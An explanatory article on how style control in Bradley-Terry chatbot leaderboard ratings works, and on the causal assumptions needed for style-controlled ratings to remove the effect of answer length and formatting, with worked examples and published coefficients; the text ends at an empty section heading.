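# When does style control in Bradley-Terry ratings remove style? The identification assumptions and how to test them

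## How does style control change a Bradley-Terry rating?

Chatbot leaderboards rank language models by asking people to compare two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Several of these leaderboards turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Voters tend to favour longer answers with more headings, bullet points and bold type, so a model can gain rating points through presentation. Leaderboard operators use style control to remove those points. They measure the length and formatting of every answer, add the measurements to the regression that produces the ratings, and publish what remains as each model's style-controlled rating. They often present it as a rating of substance, which is right only if several assumptions about the voters, the models and the regression hold. The votes alone do not establish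 most of these assumptions.

### From votes to strengths

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes the blind voting procedure on the French government's comparison site, and other sites use much the same one. A user types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can continue the conversation or stop there, then picks the answer they prefer, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps a maker's reputation out of the vote, but users still see the length and layout of the answers.

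A plain tally of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley-Terry model gets round this by giving each model a single number, its strength β, and assuming that the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two strengths:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{1-P(i\text{ beats }j)}=\beta_i-\beta_j$$

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A value of 0 means an even match, and a value of 1 means a win rate of about 73%.

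Operators estimate the strengths with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle (one vote on one pair of answers) becomes a row, and each model has a column. The row has +1 in the column of the model on the left of the screen, −1 in the column of the model on the right, and 0 everywhere else. In an arena of three models, a battle with the first on the left and the second on the right has the row (+1, −1, 0). The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The raw rating is the rating from this regression, which includes only the model columns.

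A Bradley-Terry rating needs a convention for counting ties. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses its own arena to compare ten models that AI agents had trained, and counts a tie, or a vote that both answers are bad, as half a win for each side. The rating also needs a convention for uneven sampling. Arena, the site that began as Chatbot Arena, shows new and leading models more often than others. On its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to reweight the regression so that this sampling does not bias the scores. Since July 2025, it has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

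The votes determine only the differences between models' strengths. Adding 5 to every β leaves those differences and every predicted win rate unchanged, so no number of votes could favour one version over the other. Operators therefore have to choose a reference point for the scale. The data company Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1000 on its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025), while Huang and colleagues set the average of all their models at 1000. As a result, a rating of 1100 on one site has no fixed relation to 1100 on another. If a model's rating falls when the operator switches style control on, it has fallen relative to the anchor model or the average.

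### The rating scale

Strengths in log-odds are small decimals, and leaderboards convert them to a scale that resembles chess ratings:

$$R_i=1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i$$

Since 400 divided by ln 10 is about 174, one unit of log-odds equals about 174 rating points. A gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of its battles with the lower-rated one, and a gap of 40 points means it should win a little under 56%.

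In a post on extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, Arena describes this conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and calls it purely cosmetic. If the strengths are in natural log-odds, that formula would make a 100-point gap correspond to a win probability of only 56%. Huang and colleagues, who fit their ratings the way Arena's leaderboard does, include the ln 10 in the formula, which gives 64%. Both formulas rank the models in the same order, but the ln 10 factor matters when converting a style effect into points.

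### Adding style to the regression

Before any style control, longer answers win much more often than shorter ones. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes between answers of different lengths. On Showdown, Scale AI found that the left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the right-hand answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

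LMSYS, the group that built Chatbot Arena, released its adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out the method, which adds four columns to the regression, one for each style feature:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of headers
- the number of bold elements
- the number of lists

The last three are counts of Markdown, the plain-text markup that chat windows display as headings, bold type and bullet points. For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

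$$\frac{f_{\text{left}}-f_{\text{right}}}{f_{\text{left}}+f_{\text{right}}}$$

The division makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, and so do answers of 40 and 20, but the formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, which is nearer to how a reader would see them. (Other operators normalise differently, or use the plain difference.) LMSYS then rescales each feature so that its coefficients are comparable. Huang and colleagues, following the same design, divide by the standard deviation over all battles, so that one unit of a feature is one standard deviation of the difference between two answers. With *z* for the rescaled features, the model becomes

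$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{1-P(i\text{ beats }j)}=\beta_i-\beta_j+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4$$

Each γ is a style coefficient, the change in the log-odds of winning that goes with one more unit of that feature. All models and prompts share the same coefficients, so the regression adds the same amount to the log-odds for an extra standard deviation of length whether the model is terse or verbose and whether the prompt asks for a poem or tax advice. When two answers have the same measured style, every *z* is zero and the log-odds equal the difference between the two models' new βs. That difference is the gap in their style-controlled ratings, which is why operators read the gap as the result of a match on equal terms.

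LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and published the coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect of the style features. Its coefficient of 0.249 is worth about 43 points per standard deviation, enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate, while the list coefficient is worth about 5 points. The list coefficient is more than three times as large when length is left out of the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list count picks up part of the effect of length. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other features the operator includes.

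### A worked example with two models

In a hypothetical example, model A leads model B by 40 points on raw ratings, which is 0.23 in log-odds. In their head-to-head comparisons, A's answer is on average 1 standard deviation longer than B's. Length is the only style feature, and its coefficient γ is 0.30, a little above what LMSYS found in 2024.

A's extra length is then worth 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 in log-odds, or about 52 points. Style control subtracts those 52 points from A's 40-point lead, which puts B ahead by 12. Before the adjustment, the ratings implied that A would win nearly 56% of battles against B. Afterwards, they imply that A would win about 48% if both answers had the same length.

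The subtraction is an approximation, because an operator refits the whole regression and all the strengths move together. Some of the error arises because win probability is not linear in the rating gap. If A's answers were the same length as B's in half of their battles and 2 standard deviations longer in the rest, an exact fit to those battles would put B ahead by about 11 points, rather than the 12 that subtraction gives. The other models in the arena also introduce error, because the shortcut assumes that style gaps add up along a chain of models, and LMSYS's proportional difference only roughly does so. With typical answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, each step up the chain gives 0.33, but the jump from 100 to 400 gives 0.60 instead of 0.67. For a coefficient of this size, the errors are likely to be small beside the 52 points, so this section uses 12 points for B's lead.

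The result depends on γ, which is estimated mostly from variation within pairs of models, that is, from whether A does better against B in the battles where A's answer is longer than usual. Whether verbose models win more than terse ones has little effect on γ, because each model has its own unconstrained β. If a model always writes long answers and always wins, a high β can explain all of its success.

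Suppose that, in the even split described above, A wins about 48% of battles when the two answers are equally long and about 63% when its answer is 2 standard deviations longer. These percentages correspond to log-odds of −0.07 and +0.53. Dividing the difference of 0.60 by 2 standard deviations gives a γ of 0.30, and the log-odds of −0.07 at equal length give B its 12-point lead.

Suppose instead that A's answer were exactly 1 standard deviation longer than B's in every battle. The votes between them would then determine only the sum of the strength gap and γ, which would be 0.23. They would fit equally well with a γ of 0 and A ahead by 40 points, a γ of 0.30 and B ahead by 12, or a γ of 1 and B ahead by 134. Even a million more votes of the same kind would not favour any of these. In a real arena, battles involving other models help to estimate γ, because all pairs share one γ and the length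 difference varies a good deal within some pairs. The coefficient that adjusts A and B may therefore depend very little on battles between them.

### What moved in 2024

Newer models have replaced the ones in Arena's first style-controlled tables, but those tables still show clearly how much style control can change a model's rank. The table here gives the ranks LMSYS published for nine of those models, over all prompts and over a subset of hard prompts.

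| Model | Raw | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, raw → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Aug 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
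| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Five of these models shared sixth place on raw ratings. After control for all four features, they ranked 4, 6, 9, 11 and 18. The small, cheap models fell furthest, which answered LMSYS's opening question of why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The LMSYS post also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but in its overall table the model ranks 6 both before and after control, and on hard prompts it gained one place.

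Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, and controlling for Markdown alone raised it by eight, even though, as LMSYS notes, the Markdown coefficients are second-order next to length. How far a model moves depends on the coefficient multiplied by how much the model's style differs from its rivals', so a small coefficient can still have a large effect when that difference is large. Ranks also exaggerate changes in rating. Where many models sit within a few points of each other, a 10-point shift can move one of them past half a dozen others.

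### Who uses it now

Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Its search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up on the web, is an exception. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects there and returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it investigated. The changelog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no return to style control. In May 2026, Arena added terms to the regression for ordinary chat to account for biases unrelated to style.

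Scale AI built style control into Showdown from the start. Its regression includes the differences between the two answers in tokens, number of Markdown elements and loading time, which could matter because users watch both answers arrive. At the launch in September 2025, the adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. But when Scale AI later compared versions of GPT-5 that spend different amounts of effort on reasoning before they answer, the versions with more effort ranked lower both with and without style control. Showdown still appears to be running. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, lists a ranking that includes models from April 2026, and its *SEAL Showdown Methodology* still refers readers to the 2025 report for details.

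It is less clear whether compar:IA controls for style. The French site has had a public leaderboard since November 2025 and updates it weekly, and Termignon and colleagues state that it uses Bradley-Terry models. Their description of the ranking includes no style features, so without other evidence it is safer to treat the ratings as raw.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method in a smaller study, estimating the four coefficients from their own voters, with 795 votes in the first of two rounds. The length coefficient was 0.17, below Arena's, and the list-item coefficient was 0.29, more than nine times Arena's, though with so few votes the uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval for length runs from −0.04 to 0.37). The adjustment still lowered ratings substantially. NVIDIA's own version of the model the agents had started from lost 88 points and the best of the agents' models lost 66,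 which closed the 21-point gap between them.

### Confounder or mediator

LMSYS introduced its style features as confounding variables, but conceded that the term is partly open to interpretation. It has a fairly definite meaning in causal analysis, where a confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. A mediator, by contrast, is a variable through which a cause acts.

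Length is a mediator of the effect of a model's identity on the vote. Choosing model A over model B brings longer answers, and their length helps sway the voter. The effect of length on the vote, however, is at real risk of confounding. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer works through the problem step by step. The working makes the answer longer and may also make it better, but the regression includes a variable for length and none for quality.

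Because length is a mediator in the comparison between A and B, A's raw lead of 40 points is a sound estimate of how voters choose between the two models as they actually write. B's 12-point lead after style control attempts to estimate how voters would choose if both models wrote at the same length. If length were a confounder instead, A's raw lead would be a mistake and B's 12-point lead would correct it.

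## What is a style-controlled rating supposed to measure?

Style control attempts to predict how votes would have gone if the competing answers had not differed in style. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the preference would be "if the model's and baseline's output had the same length". Their benchmark, AlpacaEval, gives every model the same 805 instructions and has a language model compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) asked a broader question about Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which language models also judge the answers: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

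Both questions are counterfactual. In the worked example, A's answers were about 1 standard deviation longer than B's, and the questions concern votes on answers that A did not write. "Same length" is fairly definite because length is a single number, but there is no agreed list of what "same style" covers. In practice, Li, Chiang and colleagues equalise length and the densities of headers, bold text and lists.

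### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For an answer in a battle, the main arrows run:

- from model identity to content, because models differ in what they know and how well they reason
- from model identity to style, because training leaves each model with habits of length and layout
- from content to style, because six steps of working take more words than one
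- from content to the vote
- from style to the vote

The prompt also affects content, style and the vote, but both models in a battle receive the same prompt.

Style is a mediator because a model's identity affects the style of its answer, which in turn affects the vote. Style cannot confound the comparison between models because it does not affect which model writes the answer. Arena draws the models at random before either one responds. It draws some models more often than others, but this does not introduce confounding as long as the odds do not depend on the prompt or the voter.

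The literature uses both "confounder" and "mediator". In the LMSYS post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (its title on Arena's site), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call style a confounder and expect the adjustment to bring a model's coefficient closer to its "intrinsic ability". Li, Chiang and colleagues also call style a potential confounder. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator when describing their method, although their abstract uses the word "confounders". Mediator is also the better word for AlpacaEval, because every model answers the same 805 instructions and so none can score higher by getting an easier set.

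The argument is weaker where users choose the models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed French votes, of which 72% came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that the user had selected. A lawyer might pick two models known for thorough memos and also tend to vote for thorough answers. The lawyer's taste would then be a confounder, because it affects both the choice of models and the vote, but the style of the answers would still be a mediator. In practice this may matter little. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning in the full sample and 20% higher odds in the random pairs alone.

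### Total and direct effects

Suppose the site replaces model B with model A in a matchup against a third model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning change by β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>. Operators can estimate this change from votes because the prompts and voters assigned to A differ only by chance from those assigned to B. In the worked example, the change is 0.23, or 40 points. This is the total effect of the swap, through both content and style, so estimating it doesn't require a definition of style.

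For style control, Dubois and colleagues took their inspiration from methods for estimating the controlled direct effect, citing VanderWeele (2011), in *Controlled direct and mediated effects*. A direct effect leaves out whatever passes through a chosen mediator. Let *Y*(A, *s*) be 1 if A's answer would win and 0 if it would lose, supposing that the answer had style *s* and the opponent's answer stayed as it was. The controlled direct effect compares A and B at one fixed style:

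$$\text{CDE}(s)=E[Y(A,s)]-E[Y(B,s)]$$

*E* stands for the average over prompts and voters. The natural direct effect lets style vary from prompt to prompt as it ordinarily would. If *S*<sub>B</sub> is the style that B's own answer to the prompt would have had, the effect is

$$\text{NDE}=E[Y(A,S_B)]-E[Y(B,S_B)]$$

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, defines both effects in this way. They are differences in win rate, whereas leaderboards work in log-odds, so the claim behind a style-controlled gap is that

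$$\beta_A-\beta_B=\operatorname{logit}P[Y(A,s)=1]-\operatorname{logit}P[Y(B,s)=1]$$

where β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> now come from the regression with style features, and logit is the log-odds of a probability.

Imposing a single fixed style can be odd. *Cross-direct effects in settings with two mediators* gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, where a controlled direct effect would require setting everybody's other illnesses to fixed levels. Fixing every answer at 400 tokens would be about as odd, because one user may want a word translated and another may want a business plan. The fuller wording in Dubois and colleagues avoids this by giving the evaluated model's answer the same length as the baseline's. Read strictly, that is a natural direct effect with the baseline as the reference, not the controlled direct effect they cite.

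The choice hardly matters if extra length is worth the same to every model, but otherwise it can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose that a standard deviation of length is worth 0.30 to A, as before, but only 0.10 to B, whose longer answers contain more padding. Cutting A's answers to B's usual length lowers A's rating by 52 points and puts B ahead by 12. Lengthening B's answers to A's usual length also makes the lengths equal, but it raises B's rating by only about 17 points and leaves A ahead by 23.

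*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that, with an interaction of this kind, the controlled direct effect differs across levels of the mediator, and subtracting it from the total effect no longer gives a meaningful quantity. A regression with one shared length coefficient assumes there is no such interaction and produces a single gap for all lengths.

In the worked example, subtraction differs slightly from an exact fit because logistic regression coefficients tend to grow when an analyst adds another variable, even one that is not a confounder. VanderWeele (2016) warns in *Mediation Analysis* that coefficients from regressions with and without the mediator are therefore hard to compare directly when the outcome is common, as wins are.

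### What has to be true

Drawing models at random is not enough to identify a direct effect, because the mediator is not assigned at random. VanderWeele illustrates the problem with a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients randomly assigned to the therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later, and were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressants wrongly implied that the drugs made depression worse, and it estimated a direct effect of therapy larger than the total effect. This was almost certainly because patients in harder circumstances were more likely both to take the drugs and to stay depressed, which randomising the therapy did not prevent.

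In an arena, the model corresponds to the therapy and length to the drugs. Anything that affects both an answer's length and its chance of winning can distort the length coefficient and the ratings that depend on it. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* argues that in mediation analysis generally, the assumption of no such common cause usually fails because the mediator is not randomly assigned.

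In the even split from the worked example, A wins about 48% of the battles where the two answers are equally long, and a leaderboard operator can count those votes. The counterfactual question also covers how A would have done with shorter answers in the other battles, where its answers were 2 standard deviations longer than B's. If the prompts in those battles called for long answers, A's win rate in the equal-length battles is a poor guide to how it would have done.

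Content is a common cause that is hard to adjust for because the model affects it. Even if an operator had a correctness score for every answer, adding it to the regression would remove from the rating part of the content difference between A and B, which the rating is meant to keep. VanderWeele sets aside confounders affected by the exposure as a more complicated case with its own methods.

For the style-controlled gap to equal the controlled direct effect, given random assignment, five assumptions have to hold:

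1. The style features cover the style that matters to voters.
2. Among answers by the same model, no unmeasured cause, content included, links style to votes.
3. Style can change while content stays the same.
4. Every model sometimes writes in the styles at which the leaderboard compares it (overlap).
5. The regression has the right form.

Operators can check overlap in the answers they have collected and compare different forms of regression. They cannot use ordinary votes to establish that the list of features is complete or that no unmeasured factor links style to winning. More data also cannot settle whether style and content can be separated at all, because that depends partly on what the words mean.

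### Can style change while content stays the same?

Writing *Y*(A, *s*) assumes that A's answer could have had a different style without changing in substance. This is often reasonable for Markdown, since a site can delete the asterisks around a bold phrase without changing any of the words.

Sometimes, though, formatting is part of what makes an answer useful. If a user asks for ten slogans in a bulleted list, an answer without bullets doesn't follow the request, yet the regression counts the bullets as presentation. A table that compares three phone contracts on price, data and notice period is easier to use than a paragraph with the same nine facts, because the reader of the paragraph has to rebuild the comparison. In Python, indentation is part of the program, and a chat window may not preserve it outside a code block, so removing the block can break the code.

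The French votes fit this picture. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in code blocks was associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding prompts and 6% lower odds on writing prompts. They sorted the prompts using unvalidated keyword rules, so the figures are rough, but the same markup is unlikely to be equally useful for both kinds of prompt.

Length is harder to separate from content than markup is, and it had by far the largest coefficient in LMSYS's regression. Suppose A answers a probability question with six lines of working and B gives only the result. Cutting A's answer to B's length would mean deleting the working, which voters may have used to check the result and which few people would call style. Even a perfect measure of quality would not help, because no answer can contain all six lines and be as short as B's, so there are no votes on such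 an answer to predict.

Making B's answer longer is no easier, because the extra words must be either new content or filler, and voters are likely to treat them differently. *Y*(B, *s*) then stands for several possible outcomes, depending on how the answer was lengthened. This violates a condition that *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* calls consistency, which requires the outcome observed at a given value of the mediator to match the outcome that would follow from setting the mediator to that value.

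Dubois and colleagues deliberately constructed an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Length control without a penalty on large length coefficients raised this to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted what the answers would have won at the baseline's length. But cutting the answers had also removed their content. Adding a mild penalty, which AlpacaEval now includes, lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

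Operators also decide what counts as style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention common refusal words as a possible feature. Those words appear because the model has declined the task, so adjusting for them would remove part of the rating penalty for not answering. Zilinskas and colleagues include vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 17% higher odds of winning. They caution that technical and topic-specific terms can raise this measure. Removing such terms from an answer about heart disease would make it vaguer.

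The assumption therefore seems safest for bold type and headers in ordinary prose, and for small changes in length. It is weakest for large differences in length on prompts that call for reasoning, code or structured output. An operator could make the question more precise by specifying a procedure, such as having one editor shorten every answer while keeping all its claims, and asking how the edited answers would fare. Dubois and colleagues did something similar when they told models to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, though a model may not be able to do both.

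### Competing readings of the score

Many accounts present the adjusted score as a rating with the bias removed. A recent example is *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* by Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026). Their model of GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, has terms for answer order, answer length and the judge's preference for models from its own maker. The length coefficient was 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), which they take to confirm that the judge prefers longer responses "irrespective of content quality".

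The coefficient cannot support that phrase, because Katoch and colleagues' model includes each language model's general ability but no measure of how good each individual answer is. If a model's longer answers tend to be its better ones, the coefficient would be positive even if judges cared only about content. Katoch and colleagues concede that nobody has yet validated at scale whether the corrected abilities track what evaluators want to measure.

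Calling a preference a bias requires a standard from which it departs. An automatic judge can be compared with human voters, and Dubois and colleagues treat the human votes in Chatbot Arena as the result that AlpacaEval should approximate. When people do the voting, their votes are the standard, so anyone who calls their preference for headings a bias needs a different standard.

That taste may be sensible. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals in teaching material helped people, on average, to remember and apply what they learned. Learning from a lesson is different from choosing between two chatbots, but the finding makes it plausible that some voters reward organisation because it helps them. If so, headings would be part of what makes an answer good, even though they can be separated from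 its content.

A more modest reading treats the score as a prediction of how A would do against B on the published questions if their styles were equal, whether or not style ought to count. A company building an app that strips Markdown and limits the length of answers would want that prediction. Because the app changes the answers, the company still needs all five assumptions. Someone who only wants to know how A fares when the answers happen to match in style needs much less, mainly overlap and a suitable regression. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their simplifying assumption that people want to compare models as if their answers had the same length. Someone who will read the answers as the models write them may not want that comparison, and the raw rating suits them better.

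Zilinskas and colleagues propose an even more modest use for the adjustment. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how sensitive a model's position is to presentation. In their view, we cannot tell from the votes whether presentation sways people independently of content or stronger models write clearer answers as part of writing better ones. They warn against interpreting a style coefficient as the effect of adding a feature to an otherwise unchanged answer, or a style-controlled rating as pure skill.

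Style control can change a model's rank by many places. On compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. The size of the change also depends on the chosen features. In the research data, which differ from the live ranking, GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when the adjustment covered formatting alone and 43 when it also covered length and language. A side-by-side display of rankings with and without style control therefore shows how sensitive they are to one particular list of features.

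The live page also shows that compar:IA applies style control by default, which settles the earlier doubt. The site describes the control as removing the influence of length and formatting. This is a stronger claim than the one made by Zilinskas, who is affiliated with compar:IA, and his co-authors.

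## What happens to style that the regression does not measure?

No list of style features is complete. Arena's original four features cover length and markup, but voters may also care whether an answer is friendly, confident or funny. How far an omitted feature distorts a rating depends on how strongly voters respond to it, how much the models differ in it, and how closely it is correlated with the features already in the regression. A short formula combines these quantities.

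### The omitted-style formula

Suppose voters respond to length, which the operator measures, and to warmth of tone, which the operator does not. In one battle, let Δs be the difference in length between A's answer and B's, and Δu the difference in tone, both in standard deviations. The log-odds that A wins are then

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,\Delta s+\kappa\,\Delta u$$

where κ is the effect of one standard deviation of tone. The operator fits the regression without the last term, so the other terms have to absorb it.

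How they absorb it depends on ρ, the slope of tone on length among answers by the same model. If a model's longer answers also tend to be its warmer ones, ρ is positive. With Δs̄ and Δū for the average gaps between A and B, the tone gap to expect in a battle with length gap Δs is

$$\Delta\bar u+\rho\,(\Delta s-\Delta\bar s)$$

Putting this in place of Δu and collecting terms gives

$$\big[\beta_A-\beta_B+\kappa(\Delta\bar u-\rho\,\Delta\bar s)\big]+(\gamma+\kappa\rho)\,\Delta s$$

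The regression estimates the gap between the models as the term in square brackets, and the length coefficient as γ + κρ. It therefore overstates A's lead by κ(Δū − ρΔs̄), which is κ times the part of A's lead in tone that A's extra length does not predict.

The derivation is approximate because it gives all models the same ρ and ignores battle-to-battle differences in tone that length does not predict. Those differences pull every logistic coefficient slightly towards zero. The slope ρ has to be estimated from answers by the same model, because the length coefficient comes mostly from variation within pairs of models. If verbose models also tend to be warm, that correlation appears in Δū and Δs̄, and ρ can still be zero.

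If tone is unrelated to length, ρ is zero and the error is κΔū. The full effect of tone then stays in the rating, however well the operator controls for length. In the running example, if A is warmer than B by 0.8 standard deviations and κ is 0.2, tone adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to A's log-odds of winning, or about 28 points. Style control put B ahead by 12 points, but B would lead by 40 if tone were also equal.

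Adding a control can also make the error larger. The table varies A's lead in tone and the slope ρ while holding κ at 0.2, the reported length coefficient at 0.30 and A's raw lead at 40 points. Positive errors favour A.

| A's lead in tone | ρ | Gap at equal length and tone | Error in the raw gap | Error after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | B by 40 | +80 | +28 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | B by 26 | +66 | +14 |
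| 0.4 | 0.4 | B by 12 | +52 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | A by 2 | +38 | −14 |
| −0.8 | 0 | A by 16 | +24 | −28 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | A by 30 | +10 | −42 |

If A's extra length exactly predicts its lead in tone, length control also removes the effect of tone, and the error disappears. If the models are equally warm but ρ is positive, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of tone, so the adjustment subtracts too much from A's rating and ranks the wrong model higher.

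Length control can increase the error when A writes longer but colder answers. In the raw rating, A's advantage in length and its disadvantage in tone partly cancel. Controlling for length removes only the advantage, so the disadvantage counts in full. With ρ at 0.4, the raw gap overrates A by 10 points and the controlled gap underrates it by 42. In general, control increases the error when the remaining style effect has the opposite sign to the removed effect and is more than half as large. Here control removes 52 points, so it increases the error if the remaining effect is below −26 points.

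*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) reports simulations of what happens when a regression omits covariates that affect who wins. In one, about a hundred competitors each met every other once, and two covariates with coefficients of 0.3 affected the results. The regression with both covariates recovered the competitors' strengths with errors of the expected size. Leaving out one covariate biased the estimates, and leaving out both biased them more. In another simulation, with a single covariate, the error of the plain Bradley-Terry model did not shrink even when the numbers of competitors and comparisons became large.

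A large κ does little harm when Δū is close to zero. Yan estimated home advantage in the 2018–19 NBA season at 0.45 in log-odds, more than twice the κ in the example. But every team played 41 of its 82 games at home, so Δū was close to zero and leaving out home advantage would hardly reorder the teams. Nothing similar keeps Δū close to zero when the omitted variable is the tone of language models.

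Even a perfect measure of warmth would not help if each model's warmth were the same in all its answers. As Yan points out, the regression cannot determine the coefficient of a fixed difference between competitors, just as it could not for a length gap that never varied.

### Longer lists of features

Operators have responded by adding more measures to the style-controlled regression. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on answers about images, added a measure of how specific each answer was. In that dataset, style control had its largest effect on captioning prompts. When both models describe a picture reasonably well, the user may have little besides presentation on which to base a choice.

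In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to Arena's four features. They counted the emojis and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each chat log and put the chatbot's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They fitted the regression with all the features, and again with only emoji and tone:

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
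|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Most of the tone coefficients shrink when the regression includes length and formatting, and the neutral one shrinks by over 40%. Tone is therefore correlated with length and formatting, and Arena's original style control was probably already removing some of its effect. Chen and colleagues call the effect of positive sentiment strong, but the length coefficient is about eight times the coefficient for a very positive tone. If they scaled the new features like the old ones, a lead of 0.8 standard deviations in very positive tone is worth about 4 points. The κ of 0.2 in the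 running example is a far larger effect, so it is better read as the effect of everything unmeasured than as an estimate for tone alone.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates aren't adjusted for model or answer length, so they overstate the effect of tone if better models are also more cheerful. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones in 65% of battles. Chen and colleagues suggest that users had asked to be roasted and preferred the models that did so. A single coefficient for very negative tone averages those battles with any in which a model was rude without being asked, which may be why it is close to zero.

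When the regression included every feature, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell from their raw ranks, while Claude 3.7, whose tone is plainer, rose noticeably. That comparison doesn't show how much tone alone moved them, because it also controls for length and formatting. Not every study uses the longer list of features, and in October 2026 Huang and colleagues still controlled for only the original four.

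A regression can also omit influences unrelated to how an answer is written. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It began counting those votes on 12 May 2026, after finding two biases in them. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a column for each bias to the regression in its text, vision, search and document arenas.

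The formula suggests that the organisation bias affected the ranking more than the position bias did, though Arena's changelog gives no coefficient for either. If Arena assigns sides at random, each model spends about half its battles on the left, so Δū is near zero. How often a model shares an organisation with the earlier turns depends on whose models people already chat with. Suppose sharing one adds 0.2 to the log-odds, and that models from A's maker wrote the earlier turns in 30% of A's battles, while models from B's maker did so in 5% of B's. A would then gain about 9 points on B from its maker's popularity. Arena can correct for this more reliably than for tone, since it knows whose model wrote the earlier turns and doesn't need to judge the text.

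### Thirteen features in the French votes

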